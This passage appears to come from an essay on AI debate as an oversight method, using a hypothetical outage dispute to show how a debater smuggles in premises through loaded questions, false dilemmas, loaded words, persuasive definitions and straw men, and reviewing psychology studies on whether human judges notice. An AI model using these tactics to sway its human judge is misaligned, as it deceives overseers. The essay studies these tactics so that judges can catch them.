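Some invented figures show how much damage a missing option can do. Suppose that, before the debate, a well-informed observer would give the update a probability of 0.3, the operators 0.3 and a hardware fault 0.4, and that exactly one of them caused the outage. A then proves that the update worked. The update's 0.3 has to be shared among the remaining explanations in proportion to their probabilities, which means dividing each by 0.7:

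- Operators: 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43
- Hardware: 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.57

If the director has instead accepted A's list, she starts with 0.5 for each of the two options, and only the operators remain.

| Explanation | Full list, before the proof | Full list, after | A's list, before the proof | A's list, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Operators | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hardware | 0.40 | 0.57 | Not listed | Not listed |

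B should win if the judge uses the full list, because the operators are probably not the cause, but A is certain to win if the judge uses A's list. A's evidence about the update is genuine, but it makes the omission of hardware more harmful. The omission inflated the probability that the operators were the cause by 0.20 before the proof and by 0.57 after it. A judge who checks only whether A's evidence is sound will miss the omission.

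A general sense that there might be another explanation would not protect the director much. Suppose she reserves a probability of 0.1 for "something else" and divides the rest equally between A's two options. After A rules out the update, the probability that the operators were the cause rises to 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. It would fall below one half only if she had reserved more than a third for causes that nobody has mentioned, and few people would do so without a reason. B needs to give her that reason by naming the storage unit and producing evidence about it.

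According to Tomić, a respondent can answer an incomplete list by adding the missing option or by questioning whether any of the listed options is true. The first reply is usually stronger, but B may not know what caused the outage. B can still ask A what rules out other causes, because A claimed that there were only two and should have to support that claim.

The option that a false dilemma leaves out is sometimes on public record. Macagno and Walton describe an American case in which a hospital sent home a feverish child, who died of a brain infection a few days later. His mother sued. The hospital argued that it could only have discharged him or admitted him as an inpatient, and that he had not been sick enough to admit. But its known policy also allowed it to keep a child for further screening and observation.

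A list of options can be complete and still mislead people who misunderstand one of them. In *Simmons v. South Carolina*, which reached the US Supreme Court in 1994, a jury had to choose between a death sentence and life imprisonment for a murderer they might think dangerous. State law made him ineligible for parole, but the judge didn't tell the jury so. Jurors who assumed that a life sentence allowed parole would have seen execution as the only way to prevent his release. Macagno and Walton count this as a false dichotomy. The jurors needed to be told that a life sentence ruled out parole, and adding a third sentence to the list would not have helped.

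### Loaded words and begging the question

An argument begs the question when a premise assumes the conclusion, or something that nobody who doubted the conclusion would accept. This can be hard to identify, because the premises of any valid argument in a sense already contain its conclusion. A useful test is whether the other side has an independent reason to accept the premise. B has such a reason to accept that the update worked, since A can show test results, but none to accept that the operators "let the system fail", which is what the debate is about.

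A single word can smuggle in a contested premise. If A says that "the operators' negligence that night" explains the outage, A has used the word "negligence" to assume that the operators were at fault. Older logic textbooks call such descriptions question-begging epithets.

*The Argumentative Uses of Emotive Language* (Macagno and Walton, 2010) analyses the sentence "Bob is a bloody criminal". The speaker takes for granted that Bob did something, such as killing John, and that it was bad. A hearer who never conceded the killing is given a verdict without evidence. Aristotle noticed the same technique in accusers who make a defendant look guilty by flying into a rage about the crime, without having shown that he did it. Cicero's example is a prosecutor who dwells on how scandalous it was for Ulysses to kill Ajax, the bravest of men, when the dispute is over whether Ulysses killed him.

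But Macagno and Walton argue that emotive words are often reasonable, and even necessary when the dispute is about values. Such words become fallacious when they discourage critical questions or hide the need for them. If the logs showed that an operator had read the alert and gone back to sleep, "negligent" would be a fair summary, and "did not take action" would be misleadingly mild. A judge who favored the blandest wording would sometimes reward the less accurate debater.

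In Macagno and Walton (2019), in *Emotive Meaning in Political Argumentation*, the authors treat an emotive word as a small argument that one can unpack and assess. Applied to A's "negligence", this gives something like:

1. The operators received a warning and did nothing.
2. Competent operators would have acted on it.
3. Failing to do what a competent person would do is negligence.
4. People deserve blame for the results of their negligence.

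B can then say which step is wrong, in this case the first. On another night, B might accept the first step and dispute the second, for example because the monitoring program had raised forty false alarms that week. If B only complained that "negligence" is a loaded word, the director wouldn't know whether B disputed the facts or just disliked the tone.

A debater can also keep a word's emotional force while changing what it describes. The philosopher Charles Stevenson called this a persuasive definition in 1938. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* recounts his example of two people discussing a friend. The first notes the friend's poor education and lack of literary references, and concludes that he lacks culture. The second points to his imagination, sensitivity and originality, and says he has far deeper culture than many better-educated people. The second speaker has changed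 the meaning of "culture" to suit the friend while keeping the admiration attached to the word.

In the outage debate, A might respond to the delivery record by saying that "real negligence is failing to prevent a failure that the hospital's equipment had detected". A has widened the word "negligence" to cover operators who never received a warning and couldn't have known about the danger, but the director may still blame them as if they had known.

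Stevenson also described the opposite technique, which he called a quasi-definition. The speaker keeps a word's descriptive meaning but changes the feeling attached to it. Macagno and Walton give the example of Donald Trump's first presidential campaign, in which he repeatedly contrasted being "politically correct" with dealing with the country's serious problems, until the phrase suggested wasting time. If A mentions "the night shift" only alongside lapses and excuses, the director could come to view the phrase in a similarly negative way, and B would have no particular sentence to object to.

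ICAR's entry fairly objects that Stevenson treats only the second speaker as redefining "culture", when the first speaker also chose a meaning for a vague word, one that excluded the friend. The older definition seemed neutral only because it was traditional. Macagno and Walton (2008), in *The Argumentative Structure of Persuasive Definitions*, hold that a persuasive definition contains an implicit argument from values. On this view, a new definition isn't necessarily a trick, and the debater who proposes it can defend it openly.

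Lawyers have disputed definitions openly since antiquity. Cicero asked whether someone who steals a sacred object from a private house is guilty of theft or of sacrilege. If sacrilege means stealing sacred things, the thief is guilty of it, but if it means stealing from a sacred place, he isn't. Both sides agree about what happened, and each has to argue for its definition.

B's best reply to a persuasive definition is to make A choose between the word's ordinary meaning and A's wider one. If "negligence" has its ordinary meaning, A has to show that the operators could have known about the danger. If it has the wider meaning, B can accept the word but deny that it justifies any blame.

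### The starting-point rule

Van Eemeren and another Dutch theorist, Rob Grootendorst, proposed one rule that covers loaded questions, false dilemmas and loaded words. Their theory, pragma-dialectics, sets out rules for a "critical discussion", in which two parties try to resolve a difference of opinion by argument. In this theory, a fallacy is a move that breaks one of the rules (Dufour, 2023, *Are Fallacies Frequent?*). Under the rule that covers these three, called the starting-point rule, a party may not falsely present a premise as an agreed starting point or deny a premise that is one.

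A breaks the first half of the rule by asking why the operators ignored the alert, offering two causes as the only ones, and referring to the operators' negligence as a known fact. B never agreed to any of these assumptions.

The second half protects A. If B conceded early in the debate that the operators had seen the alert, B can't later deny this and call A's question loaded. Without this half, a debater could escape a difficult question by withdrawing the concession it relied on.

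But B may have conceded the point by mistake. Walton considers loaded questions fallacious precisely when the asker uses them to stop the respondent from retracting a commitment, so a strict reading of the starting-point rule could conflict with his account. Macagno and Walton note that only some kinds of dialogue allow retraction. When the purpose is to find out what caused an outage, it seems sensible to let B correct a mistake, as long as B acknowledges the concession and explains what was wrong with it.

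The rule is also hard to apply unless the parties know what they have agreed on. In a critical discussion, they settle their starting points in an opening stage. In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, the debaters state their answers and begin arguing, so the judge has to infer their starting points from the transcript. A debater's silence there may mean agreement, lack of space or a failure to notice.

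Pragma-dialectics also assumes that both parties want to resolve their disagreement, whereas AI debaters are trying to win. Dufour describes a theory by Erik Krabbe and Walton in which the standards depend on the type of dialogue, so a fallacy in a critical discussion might be acceptable in a quarrel or a negotiation. The director holds the debate to learn what happened, and the rules should serve that purpose whatever the debaters want, even if one could argue from this theory that smuggling in a premise is just good competitive debating.

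### The dispute over fallacy labels

A judge who learns these names may start to see fallacies where there are none. Dufour discusses an online video in which a teacher claims to find more than fifteen kinds of fallacy in the first three minutes of a Trump campaign speech. The teacher calls Trump's remark about the size of the crowd an appeal to popularity. When Trump says that the country used to have victories and no longer does, the teacher calls it a black-and-white fallacy, another name for a false dilemma. Dufour objects that most of these remarks weren't arguments, so the teacher had to supply the arguments before finding fault with them.

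Counts of fallacies vary widely with the definition and the material. Krabbe found 26 in a 50-minute debate between two Dutch politicians, or about one every two minutes, using a definition that also covered moves such as changing the subject. The video's rate is about five a minute. The philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro has asked whether fallacies exist in practice or only in the minds of the critics who allege them, noting how few real examples textbooks contain. John Woods argues that people rarely commit the traditional fallacies and that most of these aren't even errors. Other theorists, including Trudy Govier and Ralph Johnson, think fallacies are common, and Johnson makes frequency part of his definition of a fallacy. Dufour concludes that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

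The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford raised a different objection in 2007, arguing that many textbook fallacies can be strong or weak arguments depending on their content, and that probability theory can measure the difference. One of their main examples is the argument from ignorance, in which someone concludes that a claim is false because nobody has found evidence for it.

B might need an argument of this kind. Suppose B had no record of where the alert went, and could say only that the logs show no delivery to the night shift. Suppose too that the director initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the alert reached them. If the logs capture 99% of deliveries, the absence of an entry lowers that probability to about 1%. If they capture only 30%, it falls to about 41%. The two arguments have the same form, and a judge who rejected both as arguments from ignorance would discard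 nearly conclusive evidence in the first case.

Labels could also make a judge unfair to honest debaters. Suppose a debate transcript contains 100 phrases that take something for granted, and 10 of them smuggle in a disputed premise. A judge who has memorised the textbook forms flags 9 of these 10, but also 30% of the 90 harmless phrases. Only a quarter of the 36 flags are correct. If the judge deducts points for each flag, debaters will learn to avoid ordinary phrasing.

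The same judge would miss premises that don't fit a familiar form. "The warning they received" assumes there was a warning, but it is neither a question nor a list of options, and it contains no obviously emotive word. Correctly labeling a fallacy also doesn't settle the debate, since a debater can argue badly for a true answer. The teacher in Dufour's example also knew the error of rejecting a conclusion because the argument for it is fallacious, and called it the "fallacy fallacy".

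A debater who alleges a fallacy is making a claim of its own, and the judge can ask for the details. The director can't check "That's a false dilemma" until the debater names the missing option, as in "You left out the storage unit, which had reported errors all week."

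## How well people notice these moves unaided

If debater B doesn't point out a smuggled premise, the hospital's director has to notice it herself. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people do this, mostly with trivia questions, textbook arguments and films of car accidents.

Studies haven't all tested the same ability. In some, people rate an argument as strong or weak, which a director judging a debate could do from a feeling that debater A is overreaching. In others, people have to name the fault, so the director would have to say that A assumed the operators had received a warning. A few studies measure whether the premise changes what people go on to believe, and the verdict depends mainly on that. The director might rate A's argument as weak and still come away thinking that the operators received a warning, or might not believe it despite never having heard the word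 "presupposition".

### Questions about things that weren't there

In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, Loftus (1975) showed short films to 490 students and then questioned them about the films. In one experiment, 150 students watched a car accident. She asked half of them how fast a white sports car had been going "when it passed the barn", and the other half how fast it had been going along the country road. The barn question is loaded in Walton's sense, and the film showed no barn. A week later, 17.3% of the first group said they had seen one, against 2.7% of the second.

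Perhaps the mere mention of a barn had planted the idea. To find out, Loftus ran another experiment with three groups of 50. One group answered questions that presupposed five things missing from the film, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" Another group answered direct questions about the same things, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" The third group answered neither kind. A week later, everyone answered the direct questions, with these percentages saying "yes":

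| Missing from the film | No earlier question | Earlier direct question | Earlier presupposing question |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| Truck at the beginning | 0% | 8% | 22% |
| Centre line on the road | 8% | 14% | 26% |
| Woman pushing the carriage | 26% | 36% | 54% |
| Barn | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Average | 8.4% | 15.6% | 29.2% |

Mentioning an object made people somewhat more likely to say later that they had seen it, but presupposing it had a considerably larger effect. If the same holds for debates, debater A gains more by asking why the operators ignored the alert than by asking whether they saw it. Loftus mixed the five key questions with 40 others to make them less noticeable, and a debater can likewise surround a premise with harmless sentences.

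About 70% of the answers in the presupposing group were still correct. But these people had watched the film, whereas the director has no memory of the night to check A's account against. Loftus also measured what people reported a week later, not whether anything seemed odd to them at the time, so we can't tell from her figures how many noticed the false presupposition and rejected it.

False presuppositions can also shift a belief part of the way toward what they presuppose. Loftus showed 40 students a video of eight demonstrators disrupting a class, then asked some about the leader of "the four demonstrators" and others about the leader of "the twelve demonstrators". A week later, students asked about four remembered an average of 6.40 demonstrators, and those asked about twelve remembered 8.85. Only a tenth of each group repeated the number from the question, and the difference remained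 when Loftus left those people out. True presuppositions work the same way. After watching a car run a stop sign, 53% of students whose first question mentioned the sign later said they had seen it, compared with 35% of the others. An honest debater would presumably benefit from using presuppositions too.

Loftus describes several earlier experiments with even smaller changes of wording. She and Zanni showed 100 students a film of a car accident and asked some of them "Did you see the broken headlight?" and others "Did you see a broken headlight?" Those asked about "the" headlight were more likely to say yes, whether or not the film had shown one. She and Palmer asked people how fast two cars were going when they "smashed into" or "hit" each other. Those asked with "smashed into" gave higher speeds, and a week later they were more likely to remember broken glass that wasn't there.

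A list of options can have a similar effect. Loftus interviewed 40 people who believed they were taking part in market research on headache products, and asked how many other products they had tried. They could give any number, but they reported an average of 3.3 when she suggested "1? 2? 3?" and 5.2 when she suggested "1? 5? 10?".

### When listeners suspect the speaker

Loftus's students had no particular reason to distrust her questionnaires, but a judge knows that both debaters are trying to win. *Leading Questions and Memory: Pragmatic Constraints* (Dodd and Bradshaw, 1980) tested whether knowing that a source has a motive to persuade protects people from being misled.

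In one experiment, 106 university students saw slides of a collision. Some then answered questions that presupposed four things missing from the slides, such as bushes on a street corner. One group read that a lawyer for the driver who caused the accident had prepared the questions. In a second experiment, 111 high-school students saw the slides and read an eyewitness account containing three false presuppositions. Some believed that the account came from a bystander, and others believed that it came from the driver. The table gives the average number of missing things that students later said they had seen.

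| Experiment | No false presuppositions | Neutral or unnamed source | Biased source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (out of 4) | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.54 (lawyer) |
| Eyewitness account (out of 3) | 0.58 | 1.11 | 0.78 (driver) |

In both experiments, the students with a biased source did not differ significantly from those who had read no false presuppositions. This is good news for debate, especially since nobody had taught these students about presuppositions or told them to look for them.

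I would be wrong to read the result as full immunity, though, with fewer than 40 students in each group.

Taking the averages at face value, the presuppositions kept about a fifth of their influence when they came from the lawyer and nearly two fifths when they came from the driver. The driver may be the better comparison for an AI debater, because the driver was at the scene, just as A has read the logs. A lawyer who wasn't there might be mistaken about the bushes.

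Suspicion could also hurt an honest debater. Dodd and Bradshaw checked whether the students who distrusted the lawyer were answering "no" to everything, and found that these students recognised real details about as often as the others. But nobody tested whether they would also have rejected true presuppositions from the lawyer. The director might distrust both A's "the warning they received" and B's "the worn-out storage unit".

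### The Moses illusion

People also overlook false presuppositions about things they know. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people reply "two", although they know that it was Noah who took them. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the Moses illusion, in which people answer a question without noticing its false premise, in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable, but across four such questions, participants still answered as if the premise were true 52.3% of the time. When they instead stated the premise outright, as in "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether it was true, the error rate was 26.5%. This gives some support to the earlier suggestion that a judge should restate a premise as its own sentence, although people still missed about a quarter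 of the errors.

The illusion depends on the false word resembling the true one. Moses and Noah are both male leaders from the Bible, and when Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon, the illusion disappeared. The usual explanation, from Park and Reder, is that people compare a sentence only roughly with what they remember and stop checking when the match is good enough. A's premise about the alert is similarly close to the truth, because there was an alert that night, but it never reached the operators.

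Researchers in Germany tested whether people notice the mistake in a distorted question but politely answer the question they think the speaker meant. They gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and explained that "can't say", an option on every question, was the correct answer to an unanswerable one. The students still fell for 49% of the distorted questions. They chose "can't say" for 39% of them, but also for 11% of the sound ones, so some of their successes may have come from general wariness.

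Not knowing the facts doesn't explain the errors either. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 200 Americans online and left out questions when a participant didn't know the underlying facts, the error rate fell only from 54% to 52%.

Paying people to be careful made little difference. The same researchers offered students up to €12 for correct answers and deducted money for wrong ones. In the first experiment, with 315 students, the largest payments reduced the illusion by about 16%. In the second, with 298 students, the reduction was smaller and not statistically significant. Payment did not significantly raise the number of correct answers in either experiment.

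More time helps somewhat. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) asked 100 Americans to answer each question within five seconds while memorising a pattern of crosses, then showed them the question again with no time limit. The participants correctly rejected 20.4% of the distorted questions on the first attempt and 35.9% on the second. They answered about 90% of the sound questions correctly both times, so they could evidently read the questions and knew the material.

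Slightly more than half of the answers that were eventually correct were already correct under time pressure, so people can sometimes see the problem at once. Even those who missed it weren't completely fooled. Beucler and colleagues found that people were less confident in their wrong answers to distorted questions than in their answers to ordinary ones, even when they had to hurry. So a director who feels uneasy about one of A's questions might do well to reread it, though she wouldn't know from her unease alone which word was wrong.

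Making people warier can help them notice distorted questions but also lead to mistakes. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, printed questions in a hard-to-read font. Participants noticed more of the distortions but gave fewer correct answers to an undistorted question.

### Missing options

The most direct evidence on false dilemmas comes from psychologists in Montreal, who studied the inference these arguments rely on. They told students that two statements couldn't both be true and that one of them was false, then asked what followed. For example, an animal can't be both a dog and a horse, and this animal is not a dog. Students chose from three answers, including the correct one, that one can't conclude whether the animal is a horse.

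The researchers expected people to do better when they could easily think of other possibilities. They first asked 19 students to list alternatives to each pair, then gave the reasoning problems to 230 others:

| Kind of pair | Example | Average number of alternatives listed for four pairs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many alternatives | Dog or horse | 45 | 80% |
| Fewer alternatives | Polar bear or penguin | 12 | 67% |
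| Almost none | Voting for or against a bill | 3 | 36% |

The last figure probably exaggerates the problem. The students may have assumed that someone described as voting on a bill does vote, and that someone playing heads or tails does bet. But the researchers found a similar pattern with statements about causes, such as "having a car accident is incompatible with being on time at a meeting". About 70% of answers were correct when there were many other possible causes, and about 50% when there were few.

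This is worrying for a judge who knows less than the debaters. An engineer could list a dozen ways for a records system to fail and would quickly see that A's two options look incomplete, but the director may be able to think of only a few. The researchers told the students only that the options couldn't both be true, but A also claims that one of them must be.

### Rating arguments as strong or weak

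People look much more capable when researchers ask them to rate textbook fallacies. In *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy?* (Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri, 2022), 58 Finnish volunteers read 120 short arguments and rated each "strong" or "weak". Halfway through, the researchers told some volunteers to rely on first impressions and the rest to think carefully. The first group sped up, but neither group's accuracy changed significantly, and error rates were very low throughout.

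The computer also recorded the mouse's path. When volunteers chose the wrong answer, the cursor tended to drift towards the right one first. On average, 22% of the path was on the side of the screen opposite their chosen answer when they were wrong, compared with 12% when they were right. As with the Moses illusion, people seem to have had some sense that they were making a mistake.

The researchers kept only arguments that specialists found clear, whereas real debates also include difficult cases. They wrote 63 fallacies and 57 reasonable arguments, then asked three specialists to rate them all. They dropped any argument that a specialist found hard to assess or that the specialists disagreed about, which removed 10 of the fallacies and 28 of the reasonable arguments. Almost half of the arguments written to be reasonable were therefore not clearly reasonable to all three specialists.

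Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri included false dilemmas and circular arguments among the arguments but combined the results for all types. They didn't include loaded questions, which are hard to test this way because a question isn't an argument that people can rate.

They did use a measure that separates skill from suspicion. Let *H* be the share of fallacies that a person rates as weak, and *F* the share of sound arguments that the person also rates as weak. Then

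*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a judge catches 60% of fallacies and wrongly faults 20% of sound arguments. After a lecture on fallacies, she catches 80% but faults 40%. Her *d′* is about 1.1 both times. She catches more fallacies, but only because she has become readier to call anything a fallacy.

Even people who can recognise a bad argument may not judge its reasoning. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri describe experiments by Neuman and colleagues in which people asked to assess whether the reasons supported the claim often rated how plausible the whole argument sounded instead. In other work by Neuman's group, people considered fallacies acceptable in a quarrel but not in a discussion meant to convince the other party. The director might therefore accept more fallacies if she sees the debate as a contest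 between two advocates.

Prior opinions have a larger effect. Researchers asked 1,325 Finnish adults to rate 50 bad arguments about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power from 1 (very poorly justified) to 5 (very well justified). They told them to be objective and consider only the quality of the justifications. Bad arguments for the participants' own side averaged 2.63, and those for the other side averaged 1.98. Both averages are below the midpoint of 3, so people generally recognised the arguments as poor but were more lenient towards their own side.

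On average, participants' attitudes explained 21% of the variation in ratings within a topic, and a combined measure of thinking style and scientific reasoning explained 7.4%. People who reasoned well about science and were willing to change their minds did best, particularly at rejecting bad arguments for their own views. But the researchers included strong arguments only as fillers, so someone who rated every argument as weak would have scored as an excellent judge.

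The type of fallacy mattered too. Personal attacks were the easiest to recognise, with an average rating of 1.71. Circular arguments, which beg the question, averaged 2.41, and slippery-slope arguments were the hardest at 2.67. Personal attacks are presumably easier to spot because the attack is explicit, whereas the fault in a circular argument lies in how two sentences relate. The survey contained no false dilemmas or loaded questions.

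### What half an hour of training does

Hruschka and Appel, in *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news* (2023), tested a short course on 116 German undergraduates. Half spent about 30 minutes reading about five fallacies, including the loaded question and begging the question but not the false dilemma. They studied an analysed example of each and answered practice questions with feedback. The other half read about fake news. Before the lesson, only three of the 58 students in the fallacy group recognised all five sample arguments as fallacious.

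A week or so later, the students read 12 fallacious arguments and three sound ones, and had to say whether each was fallacious and explain what was wrong with it. The fallacy group scored 1.07 standard deviations higher than the other group on the two tasks combined, a large effect for half an hour's reading. If scores follow a normal curve, the average student in the fallacy group did better than about 86% of the other group.

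The score doesn't measure whether the students also became more suspicious of sound arguments. They earned points for spotting and explaining fallacies, so a student who called all 15 arguments fallacious would have earned full marks for spotting. Hruschka and Appel don't report a separate error rate for the three sound arguments, and three would be too few to measure it well. They also don't report separate results for loaded questions, so the students may have improved mainly on other fallacies.

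The students also rated 12 news stories, half of them fake, which comes closer to testing whether bad arguments sway people. The fallacy group did no better than the fake-news group at telling real stories from fake ones. Students with higher fallacy scores tended to do better, but the correlation was only 0.37. Both groups had received some training, so the experiment can't show how either would compare with untrained people.

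A short course would probably help the director explain what is wrong with "why did they ignore the alert?" once she suspects something. There is much less evidence that it would help her suspect the right sentences, or stop the ones she misses from influencing her.

### From students to trained judges

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers, and none were professional judges or experienced debate adjudicators. Judges and adjudicators may well do better, because they expect each side to slant its case, which seemed to help in Dodd and Bradshaw's experiments, and because they can reread a transcript, whereas Loftus's students saw each film once. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri note that their volunteers were high-achieving, so the general public might do worse than the low error rates suggest.

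Familiarity with argumentation may help less than one would expect. About a third of participants in the Finnish survey said they knew quite a lot about it or more, a level the researchers described with the example of having taken a university course. When the researchers controlled for attitudes and thinking styles, this familiarity predicted only slightly better ratings, and on only a couple of topics. Participants reported their own knowledge, so some may have overestimated it.

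Knowing the subject seems to help more. Cantor and Marsh found in 2017 that expertise reduces the Moses illusion, and the Montreal students reasoned better when they could think of more alternatives. A hospital could hire a director who knows about servers, but developers propose debate for questions where no available judge knows as much as the debaters. A judge can learn to ask "what else could have caused this?" without technical knowledge, but she may still need B to tell her about the storage unit.

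## What an objection does to a contested premise

If the director misses a smuggled premise, debater B can catch it for her, but that helps only if B's objection changes what she believes. Research on framing, corrections and jury trials suggests that objections usually help, though often less than the objector would hope.

### Blocking

The philosopher Rae Langton calls this kind of objection blocking. *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act* (Langton, 2015) uses Lewis's example of someone saying "even George could win". The sentence requires that George is not a leading candidate, and that premise becomes accepted through accommodation unless a hearer blocks it with something like "Whaddya mean, even George?"

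Caponetto and Cepollaro (2023), in *The Philosophy of Counter Language*, divide the standard block into two steps. The hearer puts the unspoken premise into words, then denies it. In their example, John sees a woman he and Arthur know in a large SUV and says she'll no doubt have her husband park it. As in the hospital debate, a plain denial would leave the premise about women drivers unchallenged, so Arthur has to ask whether John is assuming she can't park because she's a woman, and call that assumption ridiculous.

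The second step is optional because asking the question, sometimes just "What are you implying?", is enough to keep the premise from being accepted unnoticed. When B has no delivery record to produce, B can still say "you're assuming the alert reached them, so what shows that it did?" and leave A to find the evidence.

On Caponetto and Cepollaro's account, a block succeeds if it stops the premise from passing unnoticed, even if the speaker then argues for the premise and wins. If the logs had recorded a delivery to the night shift, A could have presented the entry, and the director would have been right to accept the premise. After a block, the director still has to judge the evidence for the premise.

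Debaters can smuggle in rules the same way they smuggle in facts. Langton argues that presupposing a practice can establish it more powerfully than asserting it, because the speaker presents it as something everyone already knows. Suppose A says the operators "skipped the usual ten-minute inbox check". Unless B asks whose rule that is, the director may judge the operators by a standard that A made up.

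A speaker can acquire authority by acting as if she had it. Langton borrows a scene from Thomason in which a group can't decide where to eat until someone asks for suggestions, picks a restaurant and sends somebody for taxis. Because nobody objects, she becomes the leader. Debater A makes a similar bid for authority by announcing that "the only thing left to settle is how long they ignored it". Debater B then has to contest A's choice of topic as well as the premise that they ignored it.

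### What objecting costs

Besides using up words and changing the subject, a block accuses the speaker of something they haven't said. John never mentioned women in general, and A never stated that the alert arrived. A can truthfully reply "I said no such thing", which may make B look quarrelsome. Caponetto and Cepollaro add that people who block bigoted remarks risk retaliation, especially when the speaker is their boss or teacher.

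The drawbacks of objecting vary with the setting. *What's Distinctive about Blocking Implicit Toxicity Online* (Cepollaro, 2025) examines how time, space, audiences and identities change them on social networks. In AI debate, B doesn't risk angering a boss, but an objection uses up some of its word limit, and the judge may not be able to tell a necessary correction from pedantry.

A gentler method is to answer as if the speaker had meant something better. Caponetto and Cepollaro (2022) call this bending in *Bending as Counterspeech*. In one example, a professor planning a conference panel gloats, "Whoa, a men-only panel!" A colleague replies that yes, it's awful, and suggests a woman who has just published on the topic. The professor nods, and the panel ends up balanced.

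Bending works only if the speaker goes along with it. The professor did, perhaps because he didn't want to defend his remark openly, but A has no such reason. If B answers "why did they ignore the alert?" as though A had asked why the alert never arrived, A can repeat the question.

Caponetto and Cepollaro also distinguish the official record of a conversation from what each participant privately thinks happened. The professor's colleagues may treat his remark as a complaint and still remember that he was gloating. Similarly, a block can correct the transcript while the director still pictures an operator looking at an alert.

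### When A misrepresents the objection

A can also use a straw man, a distorted version of B's position that is easier to attack. Suppose B says that the alert went to a mailbox the night shift couldn't open, and A replies, "So according to B, nobody is responsible for reading alerts." Picazo's *Distorted Debates* describes the broader problem of speakers distorting the meaning of what someone else has said, and explains why the original speaker may find this difficult to challenge.

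Schumann (2022), in *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?*, tested whether readers notice that a straw man is an attack. She gave 75 French speakers 40 short dialogues. In one, Barbara says that young parents need more support because having a child is a heavy financial responsibility. Alexandre replies either "Let's raise the family allowance since the parents are under economic pressure" or "Let's raise the family allowance since it is only about the money." The second reply distorts her reason. The participants rated how much Alexandre agreed with Barbara on a scale from 1 to 6.

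| How far Alexandre seemed to agree with | Fair restatement | Straw man |
|---|---|---|
| Barbara's proposal | 4.65 | 4.42 |
| Barbara's reason | 4.65 | 4.04 |

Readers saw more disagreement in the straw men, and Schumann concludes that people are not easily fooled. But their average rating was still on the agreement side of the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so they thought Alexandre leaned towards agreeing with the reason he had just distorted. Schumann also reports earlier experiments in which people accepted a distorted reason more readily than a distorted conclusion. The director would probably notice if A misreported which side B was on, but a misreported reason would be harder to catch.

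In *Fallacies and biases*, Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024) asked whether people can name the fault in an argument. They showed 30 political exchanges to 20 left-leaning volunteers. In 20 of the exchanges, the reply was a straw man. For example, one speaker says we should do more for refugees fleeing war, and the other replies that we can't let "anyone and everyone" into the country. The volunteers rated each argument from 1 to 10 for the quality of its reasons, ignoring their own views. An interviewer then asked them to explain their ratings.

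| Reply | Straw man | Not a straw man |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 6.01 | 7.09 |
| Right-wing | 2.50 | 3.12 |

The straw men scored 0.85 points lower on average, but the volunteers mentioned the misrepresentation less than half the time. They were no better at identifying it in right-wing replies, even though mentioning it would have helped them justify a low score. Which side a reply came from made a much larger difference, 3.66 points. The sample was tiny, and the straw men dealt with different topics from the other replies, which may account for some of the 0.85-point difference.

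The volunteers had also taken a memory test. They answered questions about the first speaker's view less accurately when the questions used the straw man's wording instead of the original. The right answer to those questions was "no", which may be harder to give, so the errors don't necessarily mean that the straw man had distorted the volunteers' memories. Seremeta and colleagues attribute the errors to difficulty in reasoning from what the volunteers remembered.

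The first speaker couldn't reply in either experiment, so the results don't show how much a rebuttal would help. They do suggest that B should answer, because a director who feels that A's reply is a bit weak may not work out why. B's best answer is probably to quote its original sentence beside A's version, so that she can compare the two without knowing anything about servers. But as Schumann notes, the target of a straw man then has to explain the misrepresentation, and the discussion can turn into a dispute about who said what. That may help A if B runs out of words before getting to the storage unit.

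### Rival framings

B could respond with a competing framing instead of attacking A's wording, talking about failing equipment whenever A talks about careless staff. Political scientists have studied what happens when people hear two such framings. In their experiments, a frame emphasizes one consideration on an issue. For example, a proposed rally by an extremist group can be framed as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Unlike a smuggled premise, the consideration is usually stated openly, and both sides may agree that it matters.

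Early experimenters mostly gave people one frame or none, and found strong effects. These experiments probably exaggerated the power of framing, since people who follow a political dispute tend to hear from both sides. In a survey experiment published in 2004, people who heard both frames for a rally largely relied on their own values. Another experiment from that year used logically equivalent wordings, such as describing the same programme by its employment rate or its unemployment rate. The usual effect shrank and often vanished when people also encountered the opposite wording, or talked to others who had.

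It is reasonable to fall back on values when deciding whether to allow a rally, but the director can't use them to work out what brought down the records system. If A's and B's framings cancel out, she is left with whatever she thought before the debate, which may only be that night shifts are careless.

Opposing framings may not cancel each other out, either. In a later set of experiments, adults and college students gave their opinions on an extremist rally and on limits to urban growth. The researchers prepared one strong and one weak frame for each side and tested them in various combinations. A frame's strength mattered more than how often people encountered it, and competition between frames changed their influence but did not eliminate it.

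Repetition did comparatively little, which is reassuring because A could easily say "careless" in every paragraph. But a "strong" frame in these experiments was one that other people had found persuasive, whether or not it was right. A's story about staff who ignored a warning may well be more persuasive than B's story about a worn-out component, even if B is correct.

Researchers who later pooled many framing experiments found medium-sized effects on attitudes overall and small ones in studies where frames competed. An opponent's rival frame therefore seems to reduce the first frame's influence a good deal, on average. But most of these experiments concerned policy opinions, where there is no correct answer to compare people's views with, so they can't show that a rival frame brings people closer to the truth.

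### Corrections that don't quite work

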